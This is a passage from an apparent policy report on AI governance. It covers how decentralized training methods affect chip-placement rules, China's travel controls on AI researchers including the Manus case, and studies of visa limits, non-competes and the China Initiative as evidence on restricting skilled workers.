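Knowing where chips are is less useful if one training run can span many sites. During training, each group of chips processes a batch of text, calculates small corrections to the model's weights and shares them with all the other groups to keep every copy of the model identical. In a single data centre, this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

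Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model with 671 billion weights over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one set of corrections, with 32 bits for each weight, would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 sets, so it would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication between sites, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights and sends only the difference. A coordinator averages the differences from all sites, updates the shared model and sends it back. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites exchange 500 times less data and the model is only slightly worse. In Epoch AI's example,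 communication time would fall from 5,000 years to about ten, and storing each weight's difference in 4 bits would cut it to a little over one year.

Developers can also leave out most of the corrections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so the message was about 146 times smaller than the full set at 32 bits per correction. The machines keep the corrections they leave out and add them to later rounds, so the information is only delayed. Because the machines also exchanged corrections only every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than conventional training would have.

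### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that use these methods to train across several of their own data centres from communities that use them to pool machines over the internet. The table covers both groups, with figures from *DiLoCoX* (2025), Lidin and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

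| Run | Weights | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | Cluster with links of 1 gigabit per second | Demonstrated that the method works at this size |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Approved participants on the internet | 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Open to anyone on the internet with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips | 67% on MMLU |
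| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronising |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips | 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 run |

The results vary widely. MMLU offers four answers to each question, and the tested version of Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B slightly beat LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally in 2023 and that scored 66%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, but Meta had used almost twice as much text. Pluralis-8B gives the clearest measure of lost efficiency. Its training was 63% as efficient as training in a single data centre, so its contributors needed about 1.6 times as much computing power.

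Training is usually less efficient when it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and that training across 10,000 sites might take six times as much computing power as training at one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports better results. Models trained with its method scored 64.1% on average across a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. However, the largest models Google compared in this way had 9 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

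Training runs over the internet are still much smaller than frontier runs. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × weights × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text the model is trained on. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both rates continued.

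Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training runs will catch up with frontier runs this decade, because someone would have to supply enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. That would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but it is only a fifth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

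### Developers that link their own data centres

Large developers matter more for placement rules because they already have the chips. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres joined by its own fast network. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft and others are now building linked gigawatt-scale data centres. The news site Aigazine reports that Nvidia demonstrated training a 340-billion-weight model across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart without a meaningful loss of performance. At that distance a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds each way, so the link's capacity is usually a bigger problem than the delay.

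Electricity supply is one reason to split training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Few places could supply that much power, which is about eight times that of Colossus 2. But Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they resort to splitting training this way.

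Breakdowns are another reason to divide training across sites. In conventional training, one failed chip can stop all the others. Google's method lets the remaining sites continue, and the failed one rejoins later. Google simulated a run on 600,000 chips, close to the number at Colossus 2, with each chip failing once a year on average. Conventional training spent 69% of the time on useful work, even when it could continue on fewer chips, while training in eight separate groups spent 94%. If a real cluster of that size would give roughly the same results, the largest developers may divide their training runs even if placement rules give them no reason to.

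Splitting a training run across sites no longer requires special cables. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centres. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. A frontier model would need more bandwidth, but a large cloud company could probably buy enough.

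### Which placement rules survive

Rules that count all of a company's chips in a country are the hardest to evade by splitting training across sites. The Diffusion Rule would have kept at least half of an American company's AI computing power in the United States, whether the chips trained one model together or a hundred separately. Export licences for chips also still work when training is split, because a split run needs at least as many chips as a run at one site.

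Limits on the size of a single site are much less effective. The Dutch limit of 70 megawatts would not prevent a frontier training run, because a developer could split the run across several smaller sites. The limit can still save land and electricity in a crowded region, if that is the government's only aim.

A rule that requires some hardware to be in the country still gives the government legal authority over that hardware, but less control over a training run that is split across countries. Suppose Norland hosts one of eight equal sites and orders a halt. With Google's method, the run loses an eighth of its computing power and continues at the other seven sites. To stop the whole run, Norland would need the cooperation of the other host countries or of the company's home government. Dividing a run also makes secrets harder to protect, because in DiLoCo and its successors every site holds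 a full copy of the weights, so all eight sites would need guards. Pluralis-8B avoided this by giving each machine only part of the model.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 counts linked sites as one. This solves part of the problem, because large companies build fast connections between their own sites, but how well it works depends on what counts as a link. A definition limited to dedicated high-speed cables misses training runs like Google's, while one that includes any internet connection links nearly every data centre in the world to every other.

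A better test would count all the chips used on the same model, wherever they are and whoever owns them. An operator knows what a customer rents from it but not what they rent from its competitors, so a regulator would have to collect customer records from every operator. The rule would then be about customers more than places, and location checks would do little to enforce it.

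## China's travel controls on AI researchers, and where researchers work

China's travel controls are the main current example of a government deciding where the staff of private AI companies may go. Almost everything known about them comes from a few news reports with unnamed sources, and no outsider can count the AI researchers who need Beijing's permission to travel. There are much better data on researchers' careers, but most of the data describe moves made before the controls began.

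### From advice to prior approval

The controls began as advice. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips, which they believed had happened to a Huawei executive held in Canada. GZERO Media (2025) notes that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no formal ban.

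Stricter measures followed within weeks at DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made it famous that January. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people who said that company executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. The government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, also began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that staff working on models had to hand over their passports. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and it is unclear how many were affected.

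It is also unclear whether the company or the state decided to collect the passports. If the company did, an employee who resigns might get hers back, but a state restriction can still apply at her next job.

By May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Straits Times reprinted the Bloomberg report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The people told of the new requirement included founders, researchers and executives. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission.

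China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Restricting employees of private firms is unusual, and the way the government chooses them is also new. Bloomberg's sources said that officials select individuals by their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer. A junior engineer who knows how to keep a very large training run stable could therefore need permission to travel when her company's head of marketing does not.

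In late September 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the controls to some families. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add more over time. This suggests that officials worry about emigration as well as careless talk at conferences, because an executive whose family is in China has a strong reason to return.

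The approvals are separate from the exit bans under Order No. 841, which took effect the same month. A technology-security ban under that order requires a breach of the rules, but the approval requirement applies even to people who have broken none.

### What the reports leave out

This whole account comes from three news organisations: the Wall Street Journal for the advice, The Information for DeepSeek, and Bloomberg for the approvals and the families. Many other outlets repeated these reports, which does not independently confirm them. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The government has not published the approval rule, so outsiders don't know its criteria, how long officials take to decide or whether anyone can appeal.

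The controls probably exist, because Bloomberg's two reports, four months apart, are consistent with each other and describe practices that the state has used on other scientists for years. The number of people covered is less certain. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* suggests that it is growing towards several thousand but gives no source, and the Bloomberg report it draws on called the scope unclear. The Next Web article also describes staff handing over their passports to their employers, whereas the version in The Straits Times mentions only approvals for private-sector staff.

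The refusal rate is just as important. The requirement is mostly paperwork if officials approve 95 of every 100 requests within a week, but close to a ban if they approve only ten. No report gives a rate, and a published one could understate how restrictive the requirement is, because people who expect a refusal may not apply.

China is also moving to control the export of AI knowledge. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. It would exempt open-source technology and already public research. If China adopts the draft, more of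 what an engineer knows will count as controlled technology, and officials will find it easier to allege the kind of breach that Order No. 841 requires.

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers already publish their models' weights, so travel controls on their researchers can only protect unpublished information, such as how a team chose its training data, which experiments failed and what it plans to build next.

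### The Manus founders

The Manus case is easier to follow because the people are named, the government announced its main decision and the outcome is known. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little human help. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* says the company kept only core technical staff from the Chinese team.

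Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry soon said it would investigate. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were co-founders based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

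The Manus co-founders barred from leaving China could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law". The story came from the Financial Times, which had three sources for the meeting but only two for the ban, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*.

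On 27 April the NDRC announced that the government had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Three earlier shareholders, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, then bought Manus back for $2 billion, and it became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

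The travel ban ended as the deal was being undone. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cites a mid-August Financial Times report that China planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had also told Manus that its business would not suffer once it had separated from Meta. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that both founders were free to travel again. Realtid's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* supports this, reporting that both attended a product launch in Singapore, which took place on 28 September. The ban therefore lasted about five or six months.

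Manus has since moved closer to China. In October it said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG. All 17 jobs it advertised were in Beijing, though its overseas headquarters remain in Singapore. It is also building a team to make products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Stefanie Kam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that this was a reorganisation that tied the company more closely to Beijing, more than a rebirth.

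The ban seems to have been meant to put pressure on a business deal rather than to keep the two researchers in China permanently, since both could return to Singapore once the deal had collapsed. It is unclear how much the ban contributed to the collapse. Meta might have obeyed the April order even if Xiao and Ji had been free to travel, because a company whose founders and former investors all had to deal with Beijing would have been hard to run.

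China was also able to reach both founders only because they agreed to come to Beijing. After seeing what happened to them, some other founders who have moved abroad may decline such invitations. The order also came too late to undo the transfer of any knowledge Meta's engineers gained in the five months between the purchase and the day Meta separated the two companies' data systems.

The case is also weak evidence about frontier developers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out to Lianhe Zaobao that Manus has no large model of its own and makes money by putting other companies' models to better use.

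### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Career records can show how many Chinese AI researchers go abroad and whether they come back. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers listed on DeepSeek's main papers. Zegart and Johnston were both at Stanford University, Zegart mainly at its Hoover Institution. They looked up each researcher in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and used the institutions listed there to reconstruct where that person had studied or worked each year. In June 2026 they extended the analysis to two newer papers, including the one for DeepSeek's V4 model.

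| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Authors with any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Over half of the authors with known institutions have therefore spent their whole recorded careers in China. In the newer data, the institutions of 85 of the 356 authors are unknown. If all 85 had stayed in China, the share would be 65% of all authors, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to 65%, because the authors without known institutions in the 2025 study had published very little and were probably junior.

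Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and only three of those nine were still at American institutions. The 2026 data include 13 stays of five years or more, and most of those authors had also returned. Authors who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain.

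The study's 70% return rate can't be generalized to all Chinese AI researchers who go abroad, because everyone in the study has worked on a DeepSeek paper, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that hires mainly in China. A researcher who left Beijing for a doctorate in California and then joined Google would not be in the sample. The study is still useful for showing where one successful company found its staff.

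The career histories also contain some likely errors. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a cancer centre in Texas. OpenAlex probably merged some people who share a name, although a few AI researchers do work at such places. The study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas published profiles describe a career spent in China. Such errors would make the authors look more international than they are, so the true share with careers only in China may be higher.

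Timing is the biggest limitation in using these studies to judge the travel controls. Nearly all of these moves happened before DeepSeek collected passports in March 2025, and the latest paper appeared in April 2026, a month before the first report of prior approvals. The small fall from 55.2% to 53.5% can't be attributed to the controls, because the second study covers many more people and uses a stricter rule for including them.

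The data suggest that the controls most affect researchers who have studied or worked in the United States. An engineer who has never studied or worked abroad may have had no plans to leave, so an approval requirement makes little difference to her and keeps little expertise in China that would otherwise have left. People with American experience have contacts there and are easier for foreign companies to recruit. They also tend to be more accomplished. In the 2025 study, authors with American affiliations had a median of 565 citations, more than twice the figure for all authors. If officials select people by importance, they are probably restricting many of those who would find it easiest to leave.

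Travel controls do not stop staff from changing employers. DeepSeek's V4 paper marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left the company, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). The article also cites a Chinese newspaper's count of at least five core researchers who had left since the middle of 2025, from teams including those for base models and reasoning. Neither count shows where these people went. If they joined other Chinese companies, their knowledge stayed in China even though DeepSeek lost it.

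### Movement to and from the United States

The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, a figure that seems to come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The figure is not specific to people from China. China's controls on private AI staff are less than two years old, so much of the fall must have other causes, such as stricter American visa rules and better jobs elsewhere.

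The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American universities and companies in 2019. In 2025, it found that 87 of them were still at American institutions. This is almost the reverse of the DeepSeek result because the samples were different. Carnegie started with people working in the United States, Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked for a company in China, and most of each group stayed in that country.

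Together, the figures suggest that fewer researchers are moving to the United States but that those who settle there tend to stay. An exit control can reduce the number who leave China, but it can't directly restrict people who have already left. It may even discourage them from visiting China, because they can't be sure that officials will let them leave again.

### Whether the controls keep knowledge in or push people out

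Supporters of the controls would expect them to keep valuable knowledge in China. Someone who can't go abroad can't take a job at a foreign laboratory, let secrets slip at a foreign conference or be questioned by foreign police. The effect is probably real for the few people who know a company's most valuable secrets and would otherwise have left. It is smaller for everyone else, because researchers can still talk to foreigners online and much of their work is published.

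Bloomberg has also reported the opposite prediction, that the controls will make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers who want an international career may leave earlier. Bloomberg gives no figures for this, but the controls do create an incentive to leave early. Suppose a 25-year-old in Shanghai has just finished a doctorate and has offers from Alibaba and a laboratory in Singapore. She can leave freely today. If she joins Alibaba and becomes important enough, she may need permission for every trip, and she won't know in advance when that will happen because the criteria are secret. The controls make Singapore more attractive to her, even if she would have preferred to spend a few years at Alibaba first.

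Researchers already abroad have a similar reason to delay their return. That could be the more serious loss for China, because DeepSeek has benefited from people who spent a year or two in another country and brought home what they learned. Travel controls could leave the country with less knowledge if they stop only a few experts from leaving and discourage many others from coming back.

Both predictions can be true because they are about different people. Suppose Norland has 100 leading researchers, of whom six emigrate each year, and 2,000 graduates, of whom 100 do. If an approval requirement cuts emigration among leading researchers to two a year but raises it among graduates to 120, Norland keeps four more leading researchers each year and loses 20 more graduates. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of the 20 would have become leading researchers and how many would eventually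 have come back anyway. A government mainly worried about the next two years would probably accept it, while one planning for the next fifteen might not.

There is little evidence for either prediction so far. Xiao said that Manus received more than a thousand job applications within a day of its September launch, even though it was widely known that officials had recently stopped him from leaving the country. That suggests the ban did not deter applicants, but the figure comes from the company itself, Manus is a popular start-up, and the total does not show whether the best candidates applied. The departures from DeepSeek are also weak evidence, since nobody has published a comparable figure for the years before the passport rule.

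I would put slightly more weight on the first prediction in the short run.

The controls immediately affect people who are already important, whereas any loss of graduates and returning researchers would build up over years. This is a judgement about timing rather than a measured effect.

Better data could settle much of the question. The table lists the most useful kinds and what each prediction implies.

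| Data | If the controls mainly keep knowledge in | If they mainly push people out |
|---|---|---|
| Later jobs of senior authors on Chinese AI papers | Fewer move abroad after May 2026 than before | No change, because few had planned to leave |
| First jobs of AI graduates from leading Chinese universities | The share going abroad stays level | The share rises faster than among graduates in similar fields without controls |
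| Chinese AI researchers finishing degrees or jobs abroad | As many return as before | Fewer return, or they return later |
| Job offers by Chinese AI firms | Candidates accept as often as before, at similar pay | More candidates refuse, or firms must pay more |

A simple count of AI graduates going to the United States could mislead, because China's controls are not the only thing affecting it. If the United States tightened its visa rules in 2027, fewer would go whatever China did, and the controls would look harmless. Comparing AI graduates with, for example, graduates in other branches of computing would partly correct for this, provided that the visa rules affected both groups equally.

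Researchers could collect some of these data without the Chinese government's help. Author lists, university employment reports and conference programmes are often public, and a sudden drop in talks given abroad by well-known Chinese authors would indicate how strictly officials apply the rule. The first graduates to choose jobs after the May 2026 report are only now starting work, and publication records take a year or more to show a move, so useful results are unlikely before 2028. The most direct evidence would be the government's list of who needs approval, with the date it added each person and the outcome of each request, but China has given no sign that it will release it.

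## Natural experiments and surveys on restricting skilled workers

Although the effects of China's travel controls are still unknown, researchers have measured what happened when governments and employers restricted other skilled workers or paid them to stay. Those workers were mostly software engineers, inventors and academic scientists, whose jobs were easier to fill than those of AI safety-critical staff. But the best studies compare people or companies that were otherwise much alike, because a lottery, a drafting accident or an arbitrary cutoff decided who faced the restriction or got the money.

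### Visa limits in the United States

The H-1B is the most widely used American visa for skilled foreign workers. An employer applies for it for a particular person, who can work in the United States for three years and renew the visa once. The law caps the number of new H-1Bs for private companies each year. In fiscal year 2004 the cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and Congress later added 20,000 for people with graduate degrees.

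Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, examined whether American companies responded to such restrictions by hiring more people abroad. She linked visa records to confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals and used two research designs.

The first design uses the cut in the cap. Glennon measured how much each company depended on the visa by dividing its H-1B applications in 2001, when there were enough visas for everyone, by its number of American employees. If visa limits push jobs abroad, the foreign offices of dependent companies should have grown faster than those of other companies after 2004, but not before. The two groups' foreign workforces did grow at similar rates until 2004, and the cut then caused the most dependent companies to expand theirs by 27% more than companies that had made no applications.

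Dependent companies might have expanded abroad anyway, for example because many were technology companies while India's software industry was booming. Glennon therefore compared companies within the same industry and allowed for different trends in each country, and still found the effect. It came almost entirely from the heaviest users of the visa.

The second design uses the visa lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008, when the government received more applications within days than it could grant for the whole year and a computer picked the winners at random. The average company in the sample won visas for 46% of its applications in the first lottery and 53% in the second, with wide variation. Glennon compared each company's applications with the visas it received, adjusting for the tendency of companies with more applications to lose more. A visa shortfall equal to 1% of a company's American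 workforce raised the growth of its foreign workforce by 12 to 16%.

She calculated that companies added about 0.42 jobs abroad for each visa they failed to get. The figure was 0.93 for the most globalised tenth of companies, which had operations in at least 15 countries.

| | Average multinational | Most globalised multinationals |
|---|---|---|
| Visas refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jobs added abroad | 420 | 930 |
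| Jobs the companies do not add abroad | 580 | 70 |

Glennon found no sign that the companies hired more Americans instead, so the jobs in the last row probably disappeared. The 420 is probably an underestimate because it leaves out offices in countries new to the company, foreign multinationals, and companies founded after the cut. The study also counts jobs rather than people, so some of the 420 may have gone to engineers who lost the lottery and others to people who had never applied for an American visa.

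The new jobs were concentrated in Canada, India and China. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so companies could hire similar people there directly. Canada admits skilled foreigners more easily than the United States, and Glennon thinks companies often hired Indian and Chinese engineers to work there after failing to bring them to America. Research jobs moved the most. Companies that depended heavily on H-1B visas were also 10% more likely to start research in a new country than companies that didn't use them.

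This is the clearest measurement of displacement for skilled staff, and it is a problem for a government that limits visas to protect its technology. If the government refuses a Chinese engineer a visa for a job in California, the company could create a research job in Shanghai instead, where the government has less control over what the engineer learns and whom she tells.

For AI, the ratio probably depends on the employer. Google and Microsoft have offices in dozens of countries and resemble Glennon's most globalised companies, whereas a small evaluation company with a single office may lose the person. Frontier developers also have reasons to keep some work in one place. A company that lets staff handle its model weights only at a guarded American site can't move that job to Toronto. Glennon's data end in 2014, before American export controls and political pressure made it much riskier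 for an American AI company to open a laboratory in China.

Glennon's ratio is also less reliable for small groups, because it is an average over many companies and thousands of visas. If the government refused 50 AI specialists, the ratio would predict 21 extra jobs abroad, but the true number would depend on the plans of two or three companies and could easily be five or 45. Some specialists could also enter on an O visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability, or an L-1, which lets a multinational transfer staff from its foreign offices. An engineer hired in Vancouver might therefore still end up working in Seattle.

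### The $100,000 visa fee

A high price can keep people out much as a cap does. In September 2025 President Trump issued *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), a proclamation that made employers pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. According to Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* (2026), the payment applies mainly to people outside the United States, and not to visa renewals or to foreign students already in the country. An employer could therefore save $100,000 by hiring an Indian graduate in Boston instead of an equally good engineer in Bengaluru.

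Early figures suggest that employers did avoid the fee. According to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026), the White House says employers paid it for just over 700 petitions in the first year. Between the 2025 and 2027 visa seasons, requests to process visas at consulates abroad fell by nearly 97%. The largest outsourcing companies cut their registrations for the visa lottery from 24,946 to 2,055.

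These figures come from a government defending its own policy. Besides introducing the fee, the government replaced the random lottery with one that favours better-paid applicants. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) attributes a fall of almost 40% in registrations to the new lottery. An outsourcing company that paid low salaries had good reason to stop applying even without the fee. The fall in requests for workers from abroad is better evidence of the fee's effect, because the fee targeted those workers, but it doesn't show whether the companies hired someone in America, hired someone abroad or dropped the job.

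The courts have since interrupted the experiment. A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the agencies' rules for collecting the fee in June 2026, and a judge in California blocked enforcement in September. The government has appealed both rulings. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026) reports that the immigration service has begun approving some petitions without payment, though Trump has extended the fee until September 2027. Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, describes a separate proposal for a fee of about $103,000 on every petition under the annual cap. That fee would remove the advantage of hiring foreign students already in the country.

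A frontier developer would probably pay the $100,000 fee for a researcher it badly wanted, since that is about $33,000 a year over a three-year visa. A small company that tests models might not be able to afford it. The fee could therefore shift foreign specialists from evaluators to the developers they evaluate, even if the total number entering the country hardly changed. Nobody has published figures that would test this.

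### Michigan's accidental change to non-compete law

While visa studies examine the effects of keeping workers out, the best natural experiment on stopping them from leaving involves non-compete clauses. A 1905 Michigan law made these clauses void, as California's law still does. In March 1985 the Michigan legislature repealed the 1905 law as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without noticing the effect on employees.

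Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used the repeal to test whether enforceable non-competes reduce movement between employers. The change was an accident, which made the test more reliable. If Michigan's companies had lobbied for it because they were losing staff, any later change in movement might have had the same cause as the law. Marx and colleagues found no mention of non-competes in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis. A labour lawyer who practised in Michigan at the time told them that the change came "out of the blue", and another said that lawmakers "were not even thinking about" non-competes. The legislature had to pass another law within two years to limit the clauses it had legalised.

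The researchers followed inventors through several decades of patents. A patent normally names both the inventor and the company that owns it, so a later patent owned by another company suggests that the inventor changed jobs. The researchers compared the change in job moves in Michigan with the change in states that continued to ban non-competes, and adjusted for booms and slumps in the car industry.

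Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have been. If 100 of every 1,000 inventors would have changed jobs each year without the new law, about 92 would have done so with it. The effect was stronger for inventors whose skills were most useful to their own employer and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

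The second group is more relevant to AI. A non-compete usually stops people only from joining certain competitors, so a programmer with general skills can leave a car maker for a bank. But a speech recognition scientist may find that every company that wants to hire her is on the list of competitors. An alignment researcher who wants to stay in industry is in much the same position. She could still join a university, a charity or a government institute, so strict non-competes at developers might even help public evaluators recruit.

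Enforceable non-competes helped each company keep its staff, but they also led some inventors to leave the state. *Regional disadvantage?* (Singh, Fleming and Marx, 2018) used the same accident to study migration, and found that enforceable non-competes caused a brain drain from Michigan to states where employers couldn't enforce them. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more influence.

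An inventor could move from Michigan to California without a visa. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would need one to escape her non-compete by moving to California, so fewer people would probably leave Britain for this reason. Exit controls block the move abroad directly. The Michigan results are therefore only indirect evidence about China's travel controls. They do support one argument against those controls, that restrictions give the most sought-after people a reason to go somewhere the restrictions don't apply, at least while they still can.

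Patent records also miss anyone who changes jobs and never patents again, and AI developers keep many of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. A similar study of AI staff would need other data, such as author lists or employment records.

### Departures after the China Initiative

People may also leave a country because its government makes them feel unwelcome, even if it doesn't restrict where they live. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage, but it mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen. The Justice Department dropped the programme's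 name in early 2022.

The researchers counted a departure when a scientist with a Chinese surname first published in the United States and later listed an institution abroad on a publication. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford University brief on the published version of the study, reports 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began.

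Departures were already rising before the Initiative, so the 75% increase can't all be attributed to it. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, there were about 1,500 departures in 2018, which implies growth of 6% to 7% a year since 2010. At that rate, there would have been about 1,800 in 2021. Roughly 800 of the 2,621 departures, a little under a third, were therefore above the earlier trend.

Even those 800 may have had other causes. China was offering returning scientists money and prestige, and the pandemic disrupted careers and increased hostility towards Asian Americans. Much of the change also came before the Initiative. According to the 2022 version of the study, the number of junior scholars returning to China was already four to five times its 2005 to 2010 level by 2018. It reached five to six times that level by 2021, except in the life sciences. A stronger design would compare Chinese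 scientists with, for example, Indian scientists in the same American departments, who also lived through the pandemic but were not the Initiative's targets.

Xie and colleagues stress that the great majority of Chinese-American scientists have stayed in the United States. But even a few departures can matter. For example, Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a leading computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University.

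Scientists who stay may do less work, or different work, and a count of departures would miss this loss. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, carried out its own investigations of researchers' links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after those investigations, and that their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper said their research had suffered, and two had lost NIH funding for several years.

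This evidence applies to AI better than most, since many researchers at American AI companies come from China and the study included computer scientists. But company staff don't depend on federal grants, so they had less to fear from this programme than academics did. A security investigation of Chinese staff at frontier developers could frighten them more than the programme did, particularly if it threatened their visas.

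### Grants to scientists after the Soviet collapse

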